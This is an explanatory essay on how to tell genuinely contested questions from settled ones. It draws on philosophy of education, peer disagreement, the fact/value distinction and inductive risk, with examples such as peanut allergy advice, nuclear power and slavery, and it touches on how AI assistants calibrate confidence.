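# Deciding which questions count as genuinely contested

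## What it means to call a question contested or settled

A question is contested when informed people can disagree about the answer without ignoring evidence or reasoning badly. It is settled when an answer has enough support for a speaker to state it plainly, though new evidence or argument could in principle revise it. Anyone who explains things has to sort questions into these two groups. A teacher decides whether to hold a debate or teach a conclusion, and an encyclopedia editor decides whether to write "is" or "some historians think". AI assistants now make the same decision in conversation, on almost any subject.

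The Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave (OpenAI, 2025), gives different instructions for different kinds of questions. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the model should give the answer with the strongest scientific support. If asked whether euthanasia should be legal, it should lay out laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a stance. If asked whether slavery should be legal, it should say clearly that slavery is wrong.

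Measurement answers the question of whether the Earth is flat, even though some people reject the answer. No measurement can answer whether euthanasia should be legal, because two people can accept every fact about how patients die and still disagree over whether a doctor may help one of them to die. Whether to allow slavery is also a question about law that no measurement could answer, but it has a plain answer because the case for letting one person own another doesn't hold up. A question therefore isn't contested just because it concerns values or because people disagree about it.

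Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI replaced this version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, but that its models should still approach questions objectively unless a user asks them to take a side. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new version's added examples have such obvious answers that they teach little about difficult cases. Flat Earth and slavery are easy in the same way. Questions are harder when it is unclear what kind of disagreement exists, or whether there is one.

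### Who disagrees, and about what

Much of the careful work on these definitions comes from people who study schools, since schools have to choose what to debate. In *The Case for Contention* (2016), Jonathan Zimmerman and Emily Robertson call a question open when no answer yet satisfies most informed people and each rival position has at least one reason behind it that informed people would accept as good. According to *The Epistemic Criterion*, on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, Robertson draws four conditions for controversy from a 1937 lecture by the psychologist Edward Thorndike: people disagree; they are fairly competent on the matter; the dispute persists and they have an emotional stake in it; and it touches a matter of public concern.

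Sometimes experts disagree among themselves. If only the first two conditions hold, specialists argue and the public ignores them, as in a dispute over a literary interpretation, an example given in a review at History News Network. If all four hold, the controversy is at its maximum. The question is contested in both cases. Public interest affects whether a school should spend class time on it, which is why Zimmerman and Robertson, writing in the education magazine Kappan, say that an issue should go to the classroom only if knowledgeable people disagree about it and it matters deeply to the general public.

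On other questions, experts agree but a large part of the public disagrees with them. The dispute is real, persistent and heated, but only one side is competent to judge the question. Education Next's *On Teaching Controversy*, a review of the same book, identifies this distinction as the book's main contribution and gives evolution and global warming as examples. The philosopher Neil Levy uses the term "bad beliefs" for beliefs that contradict settled expert opinion, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. He argues that people who cannot assess the evidence themselves should defer to those who can. On that view, these questions are settled even if many people answer them wrongly.

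In other disputes, everyone accepts the facts but people still disagree about values. Euthanasia can be like this. Thorndike's competence condition helps less here than it does with climate, since it isn't obvious who the experts are. A doctor who has attended a thousand deaths knows a great deal about dying, but that knowledge alone doesn't determine what the law should permit. Most questions of value are contested, but some are settled, such as whether slavery is wrong. People who agree that this question is settled disagree about why. Some would point to the strength of the arguments and others to the near-universal agreement. Both standards lead to the same conclusion about slavery today, but they would have led to different ones in a society where most people approved of it.

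In the last situation, nearly everyone agrees but the evidence is weak. It is the easiest to miss because nobody is arguing. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of infants at high risk of allergy to keep peanuts from them until the age of three, and British health authorities had given similar advice two years earlier. No randomised trial supported this advice. There was little open dispute, so the question failed Thorndike's first condition, and a simple count of informed opinion would have classed it as settled. Under the definition at the start of this section it was contested, because informed people could have held opposing answers on that evidence, even though few did.

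Counting how many people hold each view therefore misleads. It makes climate change look more open than it is if the whole public is counted, and it made the peanut question look more settled than it was. Counting experts is more reliable than counting everyone, but only if the experts' agreement is based on evidence.

### Two mistakes

False balance is the mistake of presenting a settled question as contested. A teacher makes this mistake by splitting a class into two equal teams to debate whether human activity alters the climate. Even if both teams argue well and say only accurate things, the students will leave thinking that climate scientists are evenly divided.

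Premature closure is the opposite mistake, presenting a contested question as settled. The earlier advice to avoid peanuts is an example. The LEAP trial, published in 2015, assigned 640 high-risk infants either to eat peanuts regularly or to avoid them until the age of five. Eating them cut the rate of peanut allergy by about four fifths. Parents who had avoided peanuts were following their doctors' advice, which gave them little reason to suspect how thin the evidence was.

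It would still have been premature closure if the trial had shown the speaker to be right, because the speaker misrepresented the state of the evidence at the time.

The usual remedy for either mistake makes the other more likely. An editor who regrets creating false balance will start excluding dissenters and eventually exclude one who had a point, while an editor who regrets wrongly excluding a dissenter will start including everyone. No policy eliminates both risks, so editors have to decide how much of one to accept to reduce the other.

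### A threshold for stating an answer plainly

That trade-off fits into a short formula. Let p be the probability that an answer is right. Let A be the cost of asserting the answer when it is false, and H the cost of hedging when it is true. Suppose the other two outcomes, asserting a truth and hedging on a falsehood, cost nothing. Then asserting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and hedging has an expected cost of p × H. Asserting is the cheaper choice when

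(1 − p) × A < p × H, which rearranges to p > A / (A + H).

If a false assertion is nineteen times as harmful as a needless hedge, the threshold is 19/20, or 95%. If the two are equally harmful, it is 1/2, or 50%. Suppose an answer is 90% likely to be right and H is 1. If A is 19, the expected harm is 1.9 for asserting and 0.9 for hedging, so the speaker should hedge. If A is 1, the expected harm of asserting falls to 0.1 and that of hedging is still 0.9, so the speaker should state the answer, even though the evidence is the same.

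*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same rule for testing AI models. Each test question would include an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence exceeds a target t. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 19 points at a target of 95% and one point at 50%. These are the two cases above in another notation. Some exams for people have also worked this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

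The formula is useful mainly because it makes people state how bad each kind of mistake would be. It leaves out a good deal, including who estimates p, and the people most willing to do so are often parties to the dispute. At a threshold of 95%, the decision can depend on telling 94% from 96%, which hardly anyone can do for a question in history or nutrition. An overconfident speaker who puts an answer at 97% when 90% would be fair will assert it, with an average loss of 1.9 instead of the 0.9 from hedging.

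A low p also doesn't show that a question is contested. Kalai and colleagues asked a language model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Nobody disputes when he was born. The model lacked the information, so the honest response was "I don't know". If it had said "informed people disagree", which is the right hedge for a contested question, it would have reported a dispute that doesn't exist.

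It is hard to say what p measures for questions of value. Someone who thinks there is a correct answer about euthanasia can assign it a probability, but someone who thinks there isn't has no value to enter for p. Even where p makes sense, the formula assigns no penalty to asserting a contested answer that is true, although the listener still misses the reasons on the other side. The formula works best for disputed facts and should carry less weight elsewhere.

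The other large omission is whose losses count. A parent who reads a hedged answer on vaccines and autism may put off a vaccination, and any resulting harm falls on the child. The company that wrote the hedge bears almost none of that harm, but it would lose something if a plain answer angered some of its customers. If it considers only its own losses, it will hedge more than the parent and child would want. On other subjects the pressure is towards confidence. Of ten popular AI benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine simply mark answers right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. This sets A at zero, which lowers the threshold to zero, so any guess that might be right has a better expected score than admitting ignorance.

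A model can act on a confidence threshold that nobody gave it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers let Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, abstain from answering without telling it how sure it had to be. Over 1,000 trials, the model was more likely to abstain than answer only when its confidence fell below about 38.6%. Under the formula, that threshold implies that a wrong answer is only about 0.63 times as bad as a needless abstention. That ratio might suit a pub quiz, but few people asking about a drug dose would accept it.

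Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but that this is impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the group of users. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports one response, which is to train a single model to answer or abstain according to a target that the user writes into the prompt. The reason given is that a fixed penalty can represent only one attitude to risk. This approach helps when the user is the one harmed by a mistake, but it doesn't help the child in the vaccine example, because someone else wrote the prompt.

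Speakers could also avoid the threshold by reporting the probability p itself. This is often the best course where good numbers exist, and weather forecasters do it daily. But a probability is also a claim, so the speaker still has to decide when "97%" is well enough supported to say. Most answers also rest on dozens of smaller claims, and a paragraph that gave a probability for each would be unreadable.

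### When one system answers everyone

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec describes a system that interacts with hundreds of millions of users. The formula doesn't directly support the conclusion that such a system should be far more cautious than a teacher with thirty pupils, because a larger audience also increases the harm from needless hedging. Multiplying both A and H by a hundred million leaves the threshold A/(A + H) unchanged.

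When one system replaces many editors, mistakes are no longer independent. Suppose ten thousand editors each have a 5% chance of getting some question wrong, and judge it independently. About 500 will get it wrong, and a reader who looks at a few of them will probably notice that they disagree. Now suppose one system with the same 5% chance answers all of their readers. The average error rate is the same, but in the bad case everyone gets the same wrong answer and has no second opinion to compare it with. Losing the disagreement that would have exposed the error raises A by more than it raises H, at least for questions that experts haven't examined closely. Uniform hedging on a settled question has a similar effect, because a reader who sees the same "experts disagree" everywhere has no reason to doubt it.

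A central system does have one advantage, which is that its developer can correct it for everyone within days, while an error in a printed textbook may stay in classrooms for years. But someone has to notice the error first, and that is harder when everyone uses the same system. The system also has to serve people for whom mistakes have different consequences, often with a single default threshold for calling a question settled.

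Anyone deciding whether a question is contested, for thirty pupils or for hundreds of millions of users, has to choose a criterion and separate the facts in the question from the values. They have to measure how far experts agree, understand why the public may not, and distinguish honest dissent from doubt manufactured to cause delay. They also have to notice when a question has opened or closed, consider whether anyone should declare a question closed at all, and decide which institution, if any, makes the final decision.

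## Criteria for deciding that a question is contested

Philosophers of education have argued since at least the early 1970s about which criterion to use for deciding that a question is contested. Most of them would teach settled questions "directively", by trying to persuade pupils of an answer, and contested ones "nondirectively", by explaining the arguments on each side and aiming only at understanding.

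The easiest test is whether people disagree. Charles Bailey defended this behavioural criterion in 1971, as Bertucio (2016) recounts in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*. It takes no expertise to apply, but it counts too many questions as contested. In 2014, Californian eighth-graders had to examine whether the Holocaust really happened or was propaganda for political and financial gain. Bertucio points out that Bailey's criterion would permit this assignment, because Holocaust deniers exist. Requiring more dissenters might exclude Holocaust denial, but Petrovic (2016), in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy*, asks how many people would have to disagree, and no number is obviously right.

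### Dearden's criterion and Hand's defence of it

Under the epistemic criterion, which Robert Dearden proposed in 1981, a question is controversial if people can hold opposing answers to it and none of those answers is "contrary to reason". By "reason" he meant the knowledge, critical standards and methods of checking that people have developed so far. For example, people could once legitimately dispute what the far side of the Moon was like, but on some points they no longer can. Dearden thought people could reason well about uncertain matters, and he was answering a view, drawn from logical positivism, that would have cut moral and political education from the curriculum because these subjects offer no certain knowledge.

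Michael Hand's 2008 article *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* gave the fullest argument for this criterion, which Tillson (2017) examines closely in *When to Teach for Belief*. Hand takes the aim of education to be making students able and inclined to think and act rationally. Rational people base their beliefs on evidence and argument. Hand argues that if a teacher stays neutral whenever people disagree, students will infer that "consensus, rather than evidence or argument, is the proper warrant for belief". A teacher who endorses claims on weak or ambiguous evidence also undermines students' rationality. Hand therefore holds that teachers should teach an answer as true when the evidence for it is decisive, and otherwise leave the question open.

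Hand also had to deal with the political criterion, under which a moral question is controversial if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as basic rights and liberties, don't settle it. His main reply comes from an earlier article, *Should We Teach Homosexuality as a Controversial Issue?* (2007), which Aldridge summarises for students in *Reading Task*. Hand argues that the line between public and private matters limits what a state may force people to do. Diet is private, so the state shouldn't make anyone eat vegetables, yet schools rightly encourage pupils to eat well. They can do so because persuading people with good reasons isn't coercion. The pupil accepts the view because it is the best supported one, and has no need to fear the consequences of refusing it.

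Pupils can't leave the room, though, and the teacher marks their work, so they are under more pressure to agree than this account suggests. Even so, the example shows that a matter can be private without being contested.

### Four cases

The table applies each criterion to the same questions.

| Question | Behavioural | Epistemic | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the Holocaust happen? | Contested, if a few deniers are enough | Settled | Contested, if the criterion covers facts at all |
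| Did humans evolve from earlier species? | Contested | Settled | Contested, if the criterion covers facts at all |
| Should same-sex couples be able to marry? | Contested | Settled, if the objections are as weak as Hand thinks | Settled, if equal rights include marriage |
| Should the government raise the minimum wage? | Contested | Contested | Contested |

The minimum wage is the only case on which all three criteria agree. Economists disagree about how many jobs a given increase would eliminate, people differ over how to weigh those jobs against higher pay, and no list of basic liberties implies an hourly rate.

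The odd results in the last column arise because liberal values imply nothing about what happened in the past. Defenders of the political criterion meant it for moral questions. Limiting it to those avoids the odd results, but factual questions then need another criterion.

The epistemic and political criteria can give the same answer on same-sex marriage for different reasons. Hand's 2007 article concludes that moral objections to homosexual acts are rationally indefensible. A good objection would reopen that question under the epistemic criterion, but not under the political one, where equal rights decide the matter whatever the merits of private moral views. Hand's conclusion also doesn't settle marriage law by itself, because a person could find nothing wrong with homosexuality and still think that the state should stop recognising marriages altogether.

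### Questions that are tipping

Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who studied 21 high school teachers in three American states, proposed another test, the "politically authentic" criterion, in *The Political Classroom* (2015). A policy question is open if it is live in politics, for instance on ballots, in courts or in party platforms. They want students to prepare for the debates that matter in public life, even if some of the positions are irrational. They treat questions of fact differently. Hess told Kappan that whether humans are changing the climate is settled, but what to do about it is open.

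Hess calls a question "tipping" when it is moving between open and settled, in either direction. Same-sex marriage is an example. Bertucio reports that several teachers in the study wanted to teach it as settled and compared opposition to it with racism. He adds that opponents of same-sex marriage saw declaring the question closed as just another move in the conflict.

An issue can tip between open and settled for political reasons alone. A party can drop an issue because it keeps losing votes over it, without anyone having found a better argument, and a determined campaign can put a settled matter back on the ballot. Teachers can use the politically authentic criterion to predict which arguments their students will meet, but they need something else to judge whether those arguments are good.

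Zimmerman and Robertson's four conditions for maximum controversy, which the U.S. Intellectual History Blog sets out, draw on several of these tests. The conditions are disagreement, persistence, competence, and public concern. Anyone can observe the first two, competence is an epistemic matter, and public concern is close to what Hess and McAvoy look for. The minimum wage meets all four conditions, but evolution does not meet the competence condition.

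### Objections to Hand's argument

Hand's case relies on a guess about what students infer when a teacher stays neutral. Bryan Warnick and D. Spencer Smith (2014), in *The Controversy Over Controversies*, think the guess is wrong. When a maths teacher sets a problem without giving the answer, students don't conclude that there is no answer, because they realise they are supposed to find it. Warnick and Smith recommend "soft-directive" teaching, in which a teacher says which position seems most reasonable and why, then asks the class to consider how it could be mistaken. Hand replied that this is not a third option, because a teacher either intends to persuade or doesn't, but this reply doesn't address the maths example.

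Tillson accepts the example but sees a different problem with soft-directive teaching. If teachers use the same tone for everything, students will be as confident that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs as that dinosaurs existed. Teachers would still need some way to show that one claim is more certain than the other.

Gregory (2014), in *The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues*, wants teachers to guide the process of inquiry without trying to persuade. Tillson answers that if a class talks itself into doubting special relativity, it is probably because the physics is too hard for them. Hand argues more generally, in *Moral education in the community of inquiry* (2020), that students can also inquire into settled matters, such as a mathematical proof or an established historical fact, as long as the question still seems open to them.

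Tillson also rejects the other half of Hand's case. Hand holds that unless students see the teacher as an authority on the matter, teachers can't reliably get them to believe something on inconclusive evidence without bypassing their reason, which would be indoctrination. But Hand also says that reasonable people disagree about many religious claims. Tillson replies that if a believer has reasonable grounds, a teacher could present them to a class and persuade some students without manipulation.

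Tillson replaces Hand's arguments with an appeal to the consequences of being wrong. He calls a proposition momentous if failing to hold the correct belief about it is likely to matter a great deal. One example is that smoking greatly increases the risk of cancer. He imagines a world in which only doctors know this. A heavy smoker with lung cancer asks why nobody told him, and his doctor replies that the smoker never asked. Tillson thinks the doctors had a duty to tell people. He therefore defends the epistemic criterion only for momentous propositions. He also thinks teachers should present such a proposition as true only if experts agree on it, since teachers get most of their knowledge from experts.

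High stakes are also a reason for caution, though. Whether to keep peanuts from infants was a momentous question too, and the medical authorities had agreed on the wrong answer. Tillson's rule would have allowed a teacher to teach that advice as fact, unless "consensus" means agreement based on good evidence.

Tillson's *On Deciding the Aims and Content of Public Schooling* (2023) uses momentousness to help decide what goes into the curriculum, and the epistemic criterion to require that students' confidence match the evidence. Because confidence comes in degrees, a teacher no longer has to place a moderately supported claim in one of two categories.

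Hand applied the epistemic criterion to moral arguments that rest on scripture, and Trevor Cooling challenged the result in *What is a controversial issue?* (2012). Cooling proposed a diversity criterion, which gives more weight to disagreement between people of different beliefs, as a matter of fairness. Hand took this as an attempt to replace the epistemic criterion, but Cooling's 2014 response says that he only meant to challenge Hand's over-confidence in how much reason can decide. If the diversity criterion were used as a replacement, it would be hard to treat evolution as settled, because many people who reject it do so on religious grounds. Cooling's warning about over-confidence is harder to dismiss, because people who are sure that the other side has no good reasons have often never heard its best ones.

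Hand's 2020 article applies the criterion to moral standards. He thinks there is decisive reason to keep promises and not to cheat, but that the arguments about eating meat are inconclusive. Sowey and Lockrobin (2020), in *Against directive teaching in the moral CoI*, reply that bias and limited knowledge will often lead teachers to misjudge which standards are controversial. In a rejoinder, *Directing moral inquiry* (2020), Hand denies both that all moral standards are controversial and that sorting them asks too much of teachers. His *Revisited* (2026) returns to his original article, surveys the objections since 2008, and argues that one of them, which he calls the "value worry", fails.

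### Why reasonable people disagree

The epistemic criterion assumes that two people can reason well and still reach opposite answers. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls attributed such disagreement to what he called the "burdens of judgment". The evidence on a question may be complex and conflicting. People who agree about which considerations matter may weigh them differently. Concepts are vague, so hard cases need interpretation. People's life experience shapes how they assess evidence and values, and in a modern society those experiences vary widely. There can be strong moral considerations on both sides, and no society can accommodate every value, so it has to choose among them.

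Several of Rawls's burdens of judgment apply to the minimum wage. Studies of job losses conflict, and a café owner and a dishwasher will bring different experience to them. None of the burdens makes Holocaust denial reasonable. Asking which burden is producing a dispute is therefore useful, but it won't always settle whether the question is genuinely contested, since a creationist can also say that life experience affects how he weighs evidence. Rawls was explaining why free people will go on disagreeing about religion and morality and why the state shouldn't impose one doctrine on them, not offering a method for grading arguments.

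Even if both people started out reasonable, it isn't clear that they can stay as confident after learning that they disagree. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement, where peers are people with the same evidence and equal ability to assess it. In an example from David Christensen, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 per person while the other gets $45. Suppose each friend gets such sums right 90% of the time, independently of the other. The probability that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the reverse is equally likely. Once they know their answers differ, neither friend can be more than 50% likely to be right, so both should become much less confident.

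Adam Elga argued that people should give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own on any subject. Thomas Kelly objected that this ignores the original evidence. If two friends add the same numbers and one makes a mistake, the one who added correctly still has better support for her answer. But both will think they added correctly. Elga also pointed out that peers are harder to identify in moral disputes. Two people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related questions, so each has grounds to doubt that the other's judgement is equally good.

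A related dispute threatens the epistemic criterion itself. Roger White and Richard Feldman argue that a given body of evidence can't justify two opposing beliefs. If so, people with the same inconclusive evidence should all suspend judgement, and it would be wrong to say that each side may reasonably keep its answer. Tillson's 2023 article finds this convincing and notes that Hand is committed to the opposite view. It fits badly with Tillson's own earlier objection, which assumed that a believer could have reasonable grounds even though others could reasonably reject the belief. (The objection still works against Hand, who accepts that assumption.)

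In practice, people rarely have exactly the same evidence, so opposing answers can be reasonable even if White and Feldman are right that the same evidence cannot justify both. Either way, nobody should present an answer as settled while the evidence is inconclusive.

### Who judges what is contrary to reason

Someone still has to decide which views are contrary to reason, which Dearden recognized as a problem. He wrote that serious and mature people can disagree about whether a question is controversial, with one side thinking the answer is known and the other thinking it is open. He asked whether to settle the matter by a vote or by calling in experts, and what kind of expertise the experts would need. He took some comfort in the fact that people often at least agree that a controversial question is controversial.

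David Archard later objected to the epistemic criterion, arguing that sincere, conscientious people may never agree about which reasons are good. Hand replied that in the real world such people "are not normally confused or mistaken" and have reached agreement on important questions in most areas of life. Bertucio doubts this, because people who argue about abortion, euthanasia or torture disagree about which moral reasons are good. He draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that rival sides in modern moral debates start from premises they have no shared way to compare. Bertucio concludes that the epistemic criterion therefore reduces to the behavioural one, and whatever most educators (or the loudest) believe will count as reasonable. Petrovic adds that Hand needs to explain where the standards of reason come from and why they should apply to everyone at all times.

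Bertucio's conclusion goes too far. Under the behavioural criterion, widespread disagreement makes a question contested and widespread agreement makes it settled, so the public as a whole cannot be wrong about which it is. Under the epistemic criterion, a majority can be wrong, and a critic can show this by pointing to missing evidence, as anyone could have done with the peanut advice. But this only helps where people agree on what counts as evidence, and in moral disputes they often don't.

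Researchers who test AI models also have difficulty deciding which questions are contested. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) examines how language models handle 10 tasks on which people disagree, and finds that models are often extremely neutral when they write answers but less so when they judge them. In choosing the tasks, the researchers thought it obvious that "is a hot dog a sandwich?" has no agreed answer, but they acknowledge that people may disagree about whether "were Adam and Eve real historical figures?" has one. They argued for their own classification of some tasks and accepted the dataset creators' classification of others.

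## Separating disagreements about facts from disagreements about values

A common rule for handling disputes is to state the facts and stay neutral on values. Fact-checkers use a version of it to choose which claims to check, and many schools teach children to tell facts from opinions. The rule is also a shortcut for deciding which questions are contested, since it treats questions of fact as answerable and questions of value as open.

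The rule draws on a passage in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume noticed that moral writers move, without comment, from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be. He found this step "altogether inconceivable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* gives the usual twentieth-century reading that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about values. Suppose someone argues that nuclear power kills fewer people than coal, so a country ought to build nuclear plants. The conclusion needs another premise, such as that a country ought to choose whichever source of electricity kills the fewest people. Someone who cares more about cost can accept the fact and reject the conclusion.

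Hume is usually read as arguing that a moral conclusion needs a moral premise, but scholars disagree about whether he meant this. On another reading, he was explaining where moral ideas come from, and people who already have them can draw moral conclusions from facts, as Hume often did himself. Even the usual reading doesn't justify neutrality, because some moral premises have much better support than others.

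### Should a country build more nuclear plants?

This is a mixed question, meaning that its answer depends on both facts and values. It has at least eight parts.

| Part of the question | Status |
|---|---|
| Does nuclear power kill fewer people than coal per unit of electricity? | Settled: yes |
| Does it kill fewer than wind or solar? | Disputed among experts |
| Have recent Western plants run late and over budget? | Settled: yes |
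| Would a new series of plants be cheaper and faster to build? | Disputed among experts |
| Is deep burial the best available way to dispose of spent fuel? | Settled: yes |
| How long will the buried containers last? | Disputed among experts |
| How should a country weigh a rare disaster against a steady loss of life? | A matter of values |
| How much do people today owe to later generations? | A matter of values |

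Our World in Data, a research group, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly from air pollution, and nuclear power 0.03, including accidents. Experts disagree about how many cancers low doses of radiation cause, so the nuclear figure could be too low. Even if it were a hundred times higher, coal would still kill about eight times as many people per terawatt-hour. The estimates for wind and solar are 0.04 and 0.02, so a small change in assumptions could change how nuclear ranks against them.

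Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in the US state of Georgia started up about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, roughly double the early estimate. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 took 18 years to build. Japan finished some reactors in about four years in the 1990s, and experts disagree about whether a country that kept building one design could match that. Most specialists favour burying nuclear waste deep in stable rock. However, in 2018 a Swedish court reviewing one such project wanted better evidence that its copper containers would resist corrosion, and the government approved it anyway in 2022.

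Better evidence could settle all of these disputes, but not the ones in the last two rows of the table. Suppose one power source kills one person every year and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a thousand people. The expected number of deaths is the same. Two people can both accept this arithmetic, yet one may think the disaster is worse because it would destroy a whole town, while the other thinks each death counts equally however it happens.

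Views about duties to later generations affect estimates of the cost of nuclear power through the discount rate, the percentage by which planners reduce the weight of a future cost for each year until it is due. A clean-up bill of $1 billion due in a century counts as about $52 million today at a rate of 3% a year, and about $370 million at 1%. Two economists who disagree about the cost of nuclear power may therefore be disagreeing partly about what they owe to people who aren't born yet.

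Whether to support nuclear power is a contested question, but someone who opposes it because they think it kills more people than coal is wrong about a settled fact. Someone who knows the death rates and opposes it because they still fear a disaster is not making that mistake. Pollsters who only ask whether people support nuclear power can't distinguish between these two kinds of opponents.

### Words that describe and judge at once

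Splitting the question this way assumes that people can state the facts without judging them. Many ordinary words make this difficult because they both describe and evaluate, such as "cruel", "brave" and "rude". Philosophers call these thick concepts, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces to Bernard Williams. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, points out that a parent who calls a child's teacher "very cruel" has criticised him both as a teacher and as a man. Yet a historian can use the same word to report what a king was like.

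Defenders of the split between facts and values reply that "cruel" combines a neutral description, perhaps "causes deep suffering", with an attitude of disapproval. Putnam answers that surgeons caused terrible pain before anaesthesia but weren't normally cruel. Someone who deliberately keeps a young person from fulfilling a great talent may be very cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. It is hard to find a neutral description that fits all cruel acts and no others.

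The better reply is that people often don't need an exact translation. Two people can agree that something is an overt sexual display even if one of them refuses to call it "lewd" because she sees nothing wrong with it. Similarly, an engineer can replace "this reactor is safe" with an estimate of the yearly chance of a meltdown, and listeners can decide whether that chance is acceptable. This works even if risk and safety are thick concepts that can't be reduced to description, as argued by a research project described by CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results. Instead of calling the king "cruel", a speaker can say what he did, though choosing which of his acts to mention also takes judgement.

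### How much evidence is enough

Values also influence which factual claims people accept. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. The worse a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence needs to be. People should demand more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The threshold A/(A + H) expresses the same idea. The danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one is called "inductive risk", a term Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, credits to the philosopher Carl Hempel.

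*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) extended the argument to earlier stages of research, using studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancerous lowers the risk that people will be poisoned but makes needless regulation more likely. A regulator who receives only the totals can't see how the pathologists counted the doubtful slides.

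Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. A drug company and a paint company could then apply different thresholds to the same finding. But Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that science advisers can't avoid value judgements in practice. For example, an adviser may have to report a result as either "likely" or "very likely" when her view falls between them, and she should consider which misunderstanding would do more harm.

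Inductive risk matters much less when the evidence is overwhelming. If an answer is 99.9% likely to be right, then by the formula, hedging is better only when a false assertion would be more than 999 times as harmful as a needless hedge. People with very different values will usually agree to state such an answer plainly. They may reasonably disagree about the dangers of low doses of radiation, where the evidence is weaker.

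### Concepts that people keep arguing about

Some disputes continue because people disagree about what a concept requires. W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gave art, democracy and social justice as examples. Each names something that people value and that has several parts. Rival groups weigh those parts differently while claiming to follow the same original example. Two people could agree on every fact about a country, yet one might call it a democracy because its elections are competitive while the other denies it because the government controls the courts.

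People who disagree about whether a country is a democracy can often make progress by asking something narrower, such as whether its government could lose an election. The broad question sometimes has a clear answer. North Korea doesn't meet any serious definition of democracy, despite having "Democratic" in its official name. Narrower questions help less when a decision depends on the disputed word. If a treaty is open only to democracies, its members have to choose a definition, and that choice involves values.

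### How well people tell facts from opinions

In early 2018 the Pew Research Center tested how well Americans distinguish factual statements from opinions. Mitchell, Gottfried and colleagues (2018), in *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*, asked 5,035 adults to classify five factual statements, five opinions and two borderline cases. A statement counted as factual if evidence could prove or disprove it, whether or not it was true. Only 26% of people classified all five factual statements correctly, and 35% got all five opinions right. More people got at least three out of five right (72% for factual statements and 78% for opinions), but someone guessing at random would do that well half the time.

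People also tended to call a statement factual if it suited their party. Among Democrats, 89% classified "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as factual, compared with 63% of Republicans. The opinion that a $15 minimum wage is essential for the health of the economy was classified as factual by 37% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans.

Some of these errors may come from flaws in the test. Mitchell and colleagues classed "Government is almost always wasteful and inefficient" as an opinion, although evidence about government spending clearly bears on it. The minimum wage statement also includes a claim about economic effects. Someone who notices the factual part of a mixed statement has to ignore it to be marked correct.

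Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, analysed a 2019 survey of 2,500 Americans that reused Pew's ten main statements and added two. One of the new statements was that the Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old. This is false, but it is still a factual claim, and only 26% of respondents classified it as one. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many of the others thought people who believe it are wrong but entitled to their opinion. People who reason this way treat a settled question as contested even though no one has offered evidence.

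They also report that 45.7% of respondents got six or fewer of the twelve right, which is no better than chance. Guessing would put about 61% of people in that group, so the public as a whole did a little better than guessing. People with more education and political knowledge made fewer random errors, but about as many partisan ones.

Part of the partisan gap comes from people using the labels "fact" and "opinion" to show which side they are on. Graham and Yair, in *Less Partisan but No More Competent* (2025), ran four experiments with 10,614 respondents in the United States and Israel. The differences between political camps shrank when respondents could say whether they agreed with a statement or thought it was accurate before classifying it. Graham and Yair estimate that partisan signalling had inflated these differences by 50–60% in the United States and about 30% in Israel. Respondents'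 classifications didn't become significantly more accurate, because some people had been giving the right label for partisan reasons. A survey of what the public calls "opinion" is therefore a poor guide to which questions evidence can answer.

### Moral questions that count as settled

A rule that required neutrality on every question about values would require neutrality about slavery. Hardly anyone accepts that, and OpenAI's 2025 specification makes an exception for slavery. Putnam complains that calling something a value judgement often stops the discussion, so people never find out whether one side has much better reasons.

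Whether the wrongness of slavery was already settled in 1800 depends on why it counts as settled now. If it is settled because nearly everyone agrees, it wasn't settled then, since slavery was legal across much of the world and had many defenders. The answer also depends on whose views count. The American census of 1800 recorded about 894,000 enslaved people, roughly one in six of the population. A survey of opinion that left them out would have greatly overstated support for slavery.

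Human rights law clearly prohibits slavery today, but no such law existed in 1800. The Slavery Convention dates from 1926 and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights from 1948. The American constitution even prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Governments later outlawed slavery largely because people had become convinced that it was wrong, so the law can't be the original reason for thinking it wrong.

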